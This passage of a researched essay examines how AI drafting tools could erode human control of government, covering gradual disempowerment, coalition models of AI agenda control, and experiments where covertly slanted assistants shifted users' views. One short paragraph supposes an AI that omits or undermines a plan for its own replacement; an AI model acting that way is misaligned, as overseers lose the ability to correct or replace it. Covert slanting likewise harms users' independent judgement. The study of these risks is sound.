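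The models differed much more when Barmettler asked them to vote on 48 Swiss referendums using the official summaries. Grok voted yes on three and Mistral's model on eight, while the others split their votes almost evenly. Grok and Mistral's model opposed left-wing and right-wing proposals at similar rates, so their bias was towards the status quo. A government that asked Grok whether to change a law would probably get different advice from one that asked Claude.

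Budgets show both patterns. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models to divide up social spending for Spain and Germany. On average, they allocated 18.6% to health, compared with about 27.5% in real budgets, and also allocated less to families. But their pension allocations differed, with GPT-4o's far below the others. Real budgets aren't necessarily right, but a correlated tilt would produce this kind of shared departure from them.

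The evidence for a broader claim of similarity has been challenged. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different firms often give nearly the same answer to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that much of this similarity arises because any two answers to the same prompt resemble each other. Between 20% and 32% of answers with clearly different ideas met the original study's threshold for being alike. Some extra similarity remained after they accounted for the shared prompt, but without a comparison group of human answers, it is unclear whether models are more alike than people.

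The correlation between models' policy drafts is therefore probably well above zero but below one, though these studies don't give a figure for it. One advantage of a shared tilt is that an auditor who finds it once can warn all 50 legislatures.

### Rival suppliers and dependent leaders

Competition could limit the power of the firms. Customers who dislike a model's advice can switch to another, and the Swiss referendums suggest that they would notice a difference. Conlon and Schwardmann also found little sign that firms are competing to flatter users. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, and a comparison with 54 other models showed no trend towards more sycophancy. But competition gives buyers what they want, and an agency head who chooses the supplier may want a system that agrees with her. The people who would have preferred the junctions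 have no part in the purchase.

One can also doubt that any human gains power. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some advanced AI systems have become centres of power in their own right, alongside people, states and businesses. They base this on what the systems do in society and don't claim that the systems are persons. This description seems premature for an AI that prepares a memo on car doors, because people still choose the question, the instructions and the supplier, and could choose differently.

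A leader who makes those choices may still control less than she thinks. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal regains real authority by informing herself. An agency head who replaces her engineers with a compliant system gets her way without learning more about side collisions, and she loses the people most likely to tell her that her plan won't work. She may even have got the idea of a weaker door standard from an earlier brief that she didn't write.

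## The view that many small delegations add up to a permanent loss of control

If an agency head takes a weak door standard from an AI brief and writes it into the drafting system's instructions, the next brief will start from that standard, and after a few rounds it may be hard to find anyone who chose it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of whole institutions in this way, without any AI seeking power, and might never regain it.

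### Governments that need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why governments and economies serve people as well as they do. First, people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or by refusing to buy a bad product. Second, institutions have needed people to do nearly all the work, so a government that treats its citizens badly enough may lose its taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society.

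Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on what citizens earn and spend. Half the citizens threaten to stop working unless the government spends $10 billion on safer roads. The strike would cost the government $40 billion, so it gives in. If AI companies later pay $90 billion of the $100 billion and citizens pay only $10 billion, the same strike would cost $5 billion. That is less than the cost of the roads, so the government can afford to refuse. Citizens can still vote, but the threat of a strike, which used to back up their votes, no longer works.

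Something like this already happens in *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources and tend to answer less to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a partial preview of AI's effects. Norway is one exception. It was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive even when a government no longer needs its citizens' money. But Norway still needs people to run its hospitals and ministries, and AI might remove that need too.

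The whole argument has six steps:

1. Governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so because people steer them and because they depend on human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those results more effectively.
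5. Trouble in one of these systems makes trouble in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the power to affect their own future.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit shortens this to the claim that institutions mostly serve people because people are useful to them. The claim is bold, and the word "mostly" makes it hard to test. Some institutions look after people who are of little use to them, such as the very old, though they may do so because useful people want their parents cared for.

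### Laws and offices

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI for more and more of their lawmaking, and warn that the resulting laws could become too complex for people to understand or contest. To save time and money, government agencies also come to use AI for judgments that officials used to make. Citizens might then keep their formal rights but play a smaller part in government. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the end point as a bureaucratic state that AI runs effectively but without working means of democratic participation.

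At NHTSA the process might start with a search tool that finds crash studies faster than the staff can. A year later the tool also summarises the studies, and later it writes the first draft. Reviewers with seven days to comment use their own system to read the draft. Another system sorts the public's comments. Each change saves weeks, and the Secretary still signs at the end.

Small losses of control can add up to a large one. If each handover left people with 95% of their previous influence, they would have about 36% after twenty handovers. But nobody has measured the loss from a single handover, and some may involve none. For example, a search tool that finds a forgotten study of road junctions gives the Secretary more to choose from.

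*Gradual Disempowerment* argues where such changes lead but doesn't estimate how fast they are happening. Its peer-reviewed version, *Position* (2025), appeared at a machine-learning conference in a category for papers that defend a point of view. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of its defenders, welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* as a formal attempt at something he had been trying to say for a while. Others find it not yet formal enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) agrees that the risk is serious but says researchers still need a framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone.

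### Competition

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will delegate less, even if delegation is dangerous, partly because an institution that holds back may lose out to one that doesn't.

Suppose two countries are competing for car factories, and carmakers prefer the country that writes its rules faster. The table gives each government's benefit, with country A's first:

| | B keeps its human drafters | B delegates to AI |
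|---|---|---|
| A keeps its human drafters | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates to AI | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains a point by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore delegate and end up with 2 each, although both would rather have stayed at 3. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and it can arise even when neither government is foolish or short-sighted.

The numbers depend on AI drafts being good enough to be worth having. If a delegating government lost 2 points to errors and failed court cases, A would get 2 by delegating alone and nothing by delegating alongside B. A would then do better to keep its drafters whether or not B delegates. On this account, better AI increases the pressure to delegate because it reduces these losses.

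Governments also feel this pressure less directly than companies do. No rival agency will take over NHTSA's work if its rules come out slowly. The pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as a budget office that wants savings or a minister who has promised quick results. Rivalry between countries may be the strongest source. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that once a government treats AI as a matter of national power, slowing down to deal with lost skills can look weak rather than prudent. Two governments could in principle agree that both will slow down, but each would need to check how the other writes its rules.

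Competition matters for a second reason. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, considers what happens when teams of people and AI outcompete people working without AI. If the teams' output consistently expresses different values, much important work could come to reflect those values because it is cheaper or better, whether or not anyone prefers them. The study adds that deferring to an AI is not in itself a loss of power. For example, a minister who accepts good advice on steel thickness has lost nothing she cares about.

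### Three systems that push one another

People often use one institution to correct another. They vote for laws that restrain companies, or go on strike against a government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this stops working if the economy, the culture and the state all drift away from human control at once, and that drift in one can speed up drift in the others.

Suppose carmakers automate their factories and no longer depend on workers who might object to an unsafe car. They spend some of the savings on AI-written articles that blame side collisions on careless drivers. The ministry's drafting system finds those articles and proposes a public information campaign instead of stronger doors. This saves the carmakers more money, which they can spend on more articles. Voters may not mind the ministry's choice, since they have read the same articles.

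*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* has reservations about the argument but praises its cultural part, which holds that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. A culture that persuaded its members to stop working or eating didn't last. If AI does the work, a culture could spread without keeping people productive or alive.

### Would people put up with it?

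Jedlička's main objection is that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. People notice change, argue about it and organise against it, and he thinks a scenario that leaves this out treats the public as onlookers. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the threshing-machine riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He expects workers displaced by AI to be better able to organise than the Luddites were, because many are highly skilled.

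A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. If people lose 5% of their remaining influence every year and win none of it back, they have 8% after 50 years. Now suppose that each year they also win back a fraction b of everything they have lost so far. If a is the fraction they lose, their influence settles at

b ÷ (a + b)

If both rates are 5%, people's influence settles at half its original level. If b is 1% instead, it settles at about a sixth. Any steady recovery prevents influence from falling to zero, although keeping only a sixth might not be reassuring.

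Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with automated police and surveillance could contain a revolt, since it would no longer need soldiers who might refuse to fire. Jedlička thinks they discuss conflict too briefly, and he has a point, because unrest would probably begin long before a state could do without soldiers. But he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

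His examples fit some handovers better than others. Screenwriters knew that AI might take their jobs, but few people will protest because a memo left out an option. Public anger could still lead to general limits on AI in government, which would reduce such omissions as a side effect.

Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because countries will adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws. He expects the European Union's labour protections to soften the shock, and notes that the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how AI spreads. Such differences would leave some places for others to learn from, but they also increase the rivalry that pushes governments to delegate. His account of *lock-in*, in which early choices become hard to undo, partly supports the view he criticises. Britain settled on a railway gauge by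 law in 1846, and a ministry that builds all its procedures around one drafting system may find its choice just as hard to reverse.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument assumes institutions now serve people well enough for there to be something to lose, and for people to be able to correct mistakes along the way. If that assumption is wrong, it isn't clear whether the conclusion becomes weaker or stronger. An agency that has always favoured carmakers has less to lose from a drafting system that does the same, but it may also have fewer people who would notice things getting worse.

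Kulveit's 2025 post comes closest to a general reply, although it came out more than a year before Jedlička's paper. It describes conversations that work like a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem moves whenever somebody looks for it. For example, specialists in AI design may assume that politics will deal with it, while specialists in politics assume that well-designed AI will. This is a fair warning about how people discuss the subject, but it doesn't answer the objection that they might resist.

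### Counting coalitions

Much of this dispute is hard to settle because influence has no agreed unit. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND, an American research institute. They borrow it from *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how groups turn members' preferences into decisions.

The unit of analysis is the decisive coalition, a group able to determine the outcome. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

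Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways people can lose influence. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in the decision. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems become members of the groups that decide. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems have no vote but shape which options people see. Boudreaux said in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that this last process would be "practically invisible", because people don't know about the missing options.

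The committee of five can illustrate all three. For the last row, suppose that no option can reach the members unless the drafting system writes it:

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | People in each | Coalitions that include an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people vote and can all draft | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Two of the five lose their seats | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| An AI takes over one of the five seats | 10 | 2 or 3 | 6 |
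| Five people vote, only the AI can draft | 10 | 3 | 10 |

An AI with one vote in five belongs to six of the ten coalitions, so any of the other four coalitions can outvote it. An AI with no vote but sole control of drafting belongs to all ten. The number of people in the room and the number whose agreement a decision needs are the same in the first and last rows, so only the list of members shows the change.

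The last row describes an extreme case. Suppose Ann, one of the five, has a lawyer who can write a rule without the AI. Six of the ten majorities include her, so those six no longer need the AI. If two members can draft for themselves, nine of the ten majorities can do without it, and if three can, all ten can. On this measure, a committee can protect most of its independence by keeping one or two members who can write their own proposals, provided the others are willing to join them.

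### What a drafter can and can't do

The drafting system can stop a change but can't force one through, so the table is only partly right to treat control of drafting as membership in every coalition.

Suppose the current door standard stays in force unless the committee replaces it. Three members can vote to keep it without the system's help, but they can replace it only if the system drafts a new one. The system is therefore part of every coalition that can change the standard, and it can also keep the standard in place alone by never drafting another. Any human official who controls what reaches a committee has the same power, as did the proposers in Kormendi and Plott's laboratory experiments.

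Standard measures of voting power give different values for this. Under the Deegan–Packel index, all minimal coalitions are equally likely, and the members of each share its power equally. Each minimal coalition that can change the rule has four members, and the index gives the AI 25% and each person 15%. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, participants join in a random order, and whoever turns a losing group into a winning one gets the credit. This gives the AI 50% and each person 10%.

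Even 50% may be too low for a drafter that picks its proposals strategically. Romer and Rosenthal's budget official needed the voters' consent and they needed his proposal, yet he could raise spending until the middle voter gained nothing. If members can easily ask the system for another draft, 25% is probably too high. The difference depends on how good the members' alternatives are, which coalition membership doesn't capture.

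The model also misses influence that blocks nothing. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), an AI adviser can't vote, act or remove an option. It only sends messages to one person. The paper measures her loss as

Loss = (what she could have achieved alone) − (what she can expect to achieve with the adviser)

and judges both by the aims she had at the start. If a minister could have got a rule worth 10 to her without help, and can expect one worth 7 after taking advice, her loss is 3. With a good adviser the figure can be negative. Under the model's assumptions, the adviser's growing influence also reduces what she could still secure by ignoring it, even though her aims haven't changed. A table of coalitions would look the same throughout.

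### An end state and the way there

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. They associate this state with irreversible loss and propose monitoring how far an institution is from it.

However, the number of coalitions isn't enough to identify a loss of human control. A jury of twelve that must be unanimous for either verdict also has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, yet few people would say the jurors had lost control of the verdict. A dictator also forms a single minimal coalition, as would an AI that decided everything alone. Control depends on who belongs to the coalition, which is why Moon and Boudreaux also track membership.

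Another recent measure gives a different ranking. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) adds up the squares of the Deegan–Packel scores. By this measure, power is equally concentrated whether nine people must all agree or can decide by a majority of five, because every member counts equally under both rules. The two rules differ greatly in their number of minimal coalitions, which is one for unanimity and 126 for majority rule.

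The concentration measure can also miss a shift of power from people to AI. For the committee of five, the measure starts at 5 × 0.20², or 0.20. When the AI becomes the only drafter, it falls to 5 × 0.15² + 0.25², or 0.175. Power looks more evenly spread because there are now six participants, although each person has less of it. To detect the shift, an auditor has to separate the human shares from the AI's.

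The existence of an end state also doesn't show that institutions are moving towards it. Chess has positions in which White has lost, but that doesn't mean White is losing a particular game. Similarly, McKelvey's theorem proves that a chain of votes exists, but not that any chair will follow it. To show that institutions are moving towards the end state, a model needs a rule for how they change from one year to the next.

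The simple sum about yearly losses and recoveries has such a rule, but in it people always recover something. To get a point of no return, recovery has to weaken faster than influence does. That might happen if people need both the political standing to demand control and the skill to use it, and are losing both. Let h be the share of influence that people still have, and suppose that each year it changes by

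0.25·h²·(1 − h) − 0.05·h

The first term is recovery and the second is loss. If people's influence starts above about 28%, it moves towards 72% and stays there, but if it falls below 28%, it falls to zero. The numbers are invented, but they show that a claim of irreversibility requires evidence that recovery collapses in this way and an estimate of where the threshold lies.

MIT has described an economic model with a mechanism of this kind. In the model, people who get accurate answers from AI put less effort into learning, and a community's shared knowledge shrinks because it depends on that effort. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI can do more harm than good, and the community can pass a tipping point. This is only a model, and it is about knowledge in general rather than ministries, but it explains what drives the change.

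Moon and Boudreaux's coalitions make precise the idea that people could lose control of a decision without losing a vote. The claims that institutions are drifting that way and that they couldn't turn back are still conjectures.

### Systems that want nothing

Boudreaux gives three reasons why the loss of control would be hard to reverse: the AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might lack the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. Only the first reason requires the AI to have anything like aims.

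Social choice theory normally assumes that members of a coalition have preferences. A drafting system that proposes a budget of 65 every time by default may have none. It still limits what the committee can choose, but it is more like a fixed constraint than a sixth member. It won't bargain for more influence, and it will draft a plan for its own replacement if someone asks. A system that preferred to keep its position could leave that plan out or make it look unworkable.

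Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on people finding each handover worthwhile, so it doesn't require the AI to have aims. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, since training AI systems not to seek power wouldn't stop the process. It also means people have more ways to interrupt the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control without supervising every action if they can still challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI works. On that view, dependence on AI becomes an existential danger only if people permanently lose the means to revise those arrangements.

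*Human Empowerment in an AI Society* defines disempowerment more broadly, as any loss of influence by people or by the values they endorse. That includes one person imposing their will on others, such as an agency head who uses AI to get around her engineers. The post treats this too as a question of system design, because a power-hungry person can succeed only where the system allows it.

The committee of five still has a simple way to revise its delegation. Three members can vote to cancel the contract for the drafting system, and they can write that motion themselves in one sentence. They would need much longer to replace the 200-page safety rule the system was drafting.

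## Whether people change a machine's draft or sign it

A committee can't easily replace a 200-page safety rule, but its members can cross out parts they dislike and write their own. If they usually do this, they keep much of their control even when a drafting system writes every first version. Researchers have tested what people, mostly members of the public, do with a machine's text or advice.

### An assistant with an opinion

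In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept its words with the tab key, ask for another suggestion or keep typing. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to half of these people that social media is good for society, and to the other half that it is bad.

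Another 500 people judged the essays sentence by sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average essay by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation. The writers' own opinions moved less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

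Writers composed 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Haste explains part of the effect. Essays finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38, but those that took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20. Few writers noticed the slant. Only 10% said the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant shared their view, compared with 30% when it contradicted them.

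The assistant was far more one-sided than an ordinary one. GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a reminder of the side it was meant to argue before each writer's latest sentence. Without the reminder, the assistant would probably have agreed with some writers instead of exposing them to the opposing view.

### Warnings that didn't help

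Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two later experiments by several of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Using an assistant that favoured the tests shifted people's opinions towards them by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with writing alone. Opinions moved less among people who instead read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of its words.

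The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions again moved towards the assistant's position. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift, says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so we don't know how long the new opinions last.

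If these results carry over to ministries, a slanted assistant would influence the analyst before the minister. An analyst who uses one to write a memo on car doors may come to share its slant. If the minister then asks the analyst whether she stands by the memo, she will honestly say yes, but her answer won't be an independent check on the assistant.

### A mayor's budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied a task closer to a political decision. They asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide its money among four services. Each person proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5, had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

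People moved towards the chatbot's position even when it was the opposite of their own party's. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points:

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

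In both rows, about 8% of the budget moved from one pair of services to the other. Conversations averaged only five messages. All the chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative one, for example, talked more about security, and the liberal one more about fairness.

About 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and they seem to have been swayed as much as those who didn't. But the groups were small, so Fisher and colleagues may have missed a modest difference. People who said they knew more than average about AI were somewhat less affected on a few measures.

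These mayors had no voters, party or finance department to answer to, so a real mayor would probably change her budget less in response to the chatbot. But these mayors had also written their own budgets before using it. An official who works from an AI draft often has no budget of her own to compare it with.

### Starting from someone else's text

A *default* is what happens if a person does nothing. In an online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), 42% of people agreed to become organ donors when they had to opt in, but 82% remained donors when they had to opt out. The wording of a draft is a default because it stays unless someone changes it.

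Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while showing them replays of essays they had just written with an opinionated AI assistant. Many kept any suggestion they broadly agreed with, and some kept whatever didn't contradict their views. "For me, suggestions are more like a default," one participant said. Two said that after a few good suggestions they started accepting new ones without reading to the end.

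*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point, even when making changes. In an experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006), German legal professionals rolled a pair of dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. The dice were loaded to give a total of 3 or 9. Those who rolled 3 gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled 9 gave about eight. They all chose their own sentences instead of accepting a default, and they had no reason to think the roll was relevant to the case.

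Ideas can also act as anchors. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society", which weakened the claim but kept its subject. Another described an edited passage as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Some who rejected a suggestion went on to argue against it, so their topic still came from the assistant. In a separate analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, Bhat and colleagues found that essays tended to cover the topics in the assistant's suggestions, even after accounting for text that writers had accepted directly.

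An official who rejects a draft's door standard might similarly write a long and careful case for a different one. One possible remedy is to ask the system for only an outline. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people's writing stayed closer to the AI's when it gave them a complete answer than when it gave them an outline.

### Following advice that is visibly wrong

Automation bias is easiest to see when people could have found the right answer themselves. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to play doctors and judge whether each tissue sample had more dark or light cells. Participants first had to pass a practice test. An AI then labelled each sample. It mislabelled one in six, and the mislabelled samples were always of the same type.

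In the first experiment, 175 students received different descriptions of the AI:

| What the students read about the AI | Errors on the samples it got wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |

The second and third descriptions mean the same thing, but only the one that mentioned errors led to clearly better results than no description. It did so only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. Students who read nothing about accuracy later gave the best estimate of how often the AI was wrong, even though they had followed its bad advice most often. Knowing a system's overall error rate therefore doesn't tell people which answers to distrust.

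In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors. But in a third, people who had the AI and a warning still did worse than people who had no AI.

Warnings helped here but not with the essays, probably because a tissue sample has a right answer that anyone can find by looking again, while an opinion on fracking doesn't. A policy memo contains both kinds of material, so a warning might make an official recheck a crash statistic without changing how far she accepts the memo's priorities.

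In *Human or machine?*, a study of how people edit translations, 93% of the 60 participants said they check a text more closely if they think AI wrote it. Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's might be more useful than trusting them to be vigilant. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their own answer only about a third of the time.

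### The price of checking and the price of being wrong

An official may also sign a draft because checking it costs more than it is worth to her. Let p be the chance that the draft has a serious flaw, d the chance that a check would find it, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of checking. She gains from a check if

p·d·L > c

Suppose that a serious flaw causes her agency 200 hours of extra work, that 10% of drafts have one, and that a check takes 8 hours and finds half of them. A check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 hours, which is more than it takes, so she should do it. If the system improves and only 2% of drafts are flawed, a check saves an average of 2 hours, so she should stop checking. She then catches no flaws, but the time her agency can expect to spend on checks and extra work falls from 18 hours per draft to 4.

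This is a good reason to sign more and read less, but it leaves out harm to other people. If a weak door standard would also injure people, and she counts that harm as another 1,800 hours, checking is worth 20 hours even with the improved system.

Checking an assistant's suggestions takes a lot of time, even for short texts. In 1,291 sessions studied by Bhat and colleagues, writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone, partly because they had to read and judge its suggestions.

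Blame can discourage an official from changing a draft even after she has read it and suspects a mistake. Ming emperors could reject the replies pasted onto their papers without answering to a superior, but most officials can't. Let q be the chance that she is right and the draft is wrong, K the blame she would get for wrongly overruling the system, and k the blame for wrongly following it. If she wants only to avoid blame, she overrules it when

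q > K ÷ (K + k)

If wrongly overruling the system and wrongly following it are equally bad for a reviewer, she acts on her own judgment whenever she thinks she is more likely to be right. If wrongly overruling it brings three times as much blame, she has to be at least 75% sure she is right.

It isn't clear that workplaces punish people more for overruling AI than for following it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who work with AI in healthcare, finance and management. At the banks in the study, automated systems approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain to customers refusals they hadn't made. This suggests that people can be held responsible for a machine's decisions, but the study didn't compare the blame for overruling a system with that for following it. If following a bad draft is as dangerous for an official's career as overruling the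 system, she has a strong reason to check the draft.

### People who overrule the machine

The best evidence against blind deference comes from a Dutch experiment reported in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021). Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. Both groups were told that the scores were 95% accurate.

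The scores and evaluations conflicted on purpose. The teacher with the lowest score always had a positive or mixed evaluation, and one of the others had a negative one. Across the first two studies, 1,509 Dutch citizens chose as follows:

| Teacher they let go | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the lowest score | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| The one with the worst evaluation | 79.9% | 82.3% |
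| The remaining one | 9.0% | 7.2% |

Nearly nine in ten therefore went against the score, and they were about as willing to reject an algorithm's score as a human expert's.

The second study also tested *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a typically Dutch one. The share who let her go rose from 8.6% to 12.3%, whether the score came from an algorithm or from people. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test, 0.08 on a two-sided test).

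Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They again found no special deference to algorithms, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They ran the study in February 2021, a month after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from citizens, although the civil servants might have behaved differently a year earlier.

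Judges sometimes go back to their old habits too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, which in 2011 made courts use risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Releases rose at first, but most of the increase disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to overrule a low-risk score when the defendant was black. This is selective adherence in real courtrooms, so human review can add bias as well as remove it.

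In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials who used algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool's advice with their own judgment, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. They might have been reluctant to admit deferring, but their accounts agree with the Dutch experiments.

These results show that people can resist a machine's output when they have other information to compare it with. The school board had a written evaluation next to each score, and a judge can read the case file and see the defendant. A drafting system might combine the evaluation and the score into one recommendation, which would hide any conflict between them from the board. None of these studies gave a minister or legislator a policy draft. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA* lists automation bias and selective adherence as risks when civil servants design policy with AI, and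 calls for more research.

### How to read an override rate

A government can't tell whether officials control what they sign just by counting how often they reject or change AI drafts. Suppose three agency heads each receive 100 drafts a year and send back five. The first received five bad drafts and caught them all. The second received 40 bad drafts and read too quickly to notice most of them. The third's staff know what she wants and word their requests to the system accordingly, so she rarely has anything to object to. All three have an override rate of 5%, but only the first and third control what they sign.

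A high rate can mislead too. Suppose that an agency runs an exercise in which half of its officials, chosen at random, get a draft with a door standard of 65, and the others get one with a standard of 35. Everybody changes the number. The first group's final standards average 56, and the second group's average 44. The share of the difference between the drafts that survives is

(56 − 44) ÷ (65 − 35) = 0.4

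The override rate is 100%, but the draft still has 40% of the influence it would have if everyone signed it unchanged. A result of 0 would mean the draft had no effect on the average standard. Jakesch and colleagues likewise chose at random which slant each writer got, so their experiment could detect an influence on people who had written most of their sentences themselves.

Such an exercise measures influence without requiring agreement on the best standard. An agency could measure how carefully officials read by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many they find. Niu suggests also looking at what happens when users disagree with a system or ask to verify its output, which would help distinguish a careful agency head from a hurried one.

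Signing a text also doesn't prove that it expresses the signer's opinion. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI-written paragraphs made people's political opinions seem more extreme to readers, and that most of the writers disliked this effect.

### When relying on a score counts as deciding

European courts have faced a version of this question in cases about credit. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from making fully automated decisions about people when the consequences are legal or similarly serious. An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

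The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in December 2023 (case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after a poor credit score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating company. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

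The judges worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could then avoid the rule because it hadn't refused anyone, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority as well as formal authority.

The court didn't say how strongly a bank must rely on the score. A high rate of agreement between the score and the bank's decisions doesn't prove strong reliance by itself, because a bank that assessed every applicant independently would also usually agree with an accurate score. A better test is whether the bank would have decided differently if the same applicant had received a different score.

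In February 2025, the court ruled on a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), in which a phone company had refused an applicant a contract costing about €10 a month. It held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated assessment used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that organisations could use a fully automated decision to enter into or carry out a contract even when a person could have made the decision.

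The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias. But Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision. A bank employee who looks at every score for ten seconds might therefore count as either a safeguard or a formality.

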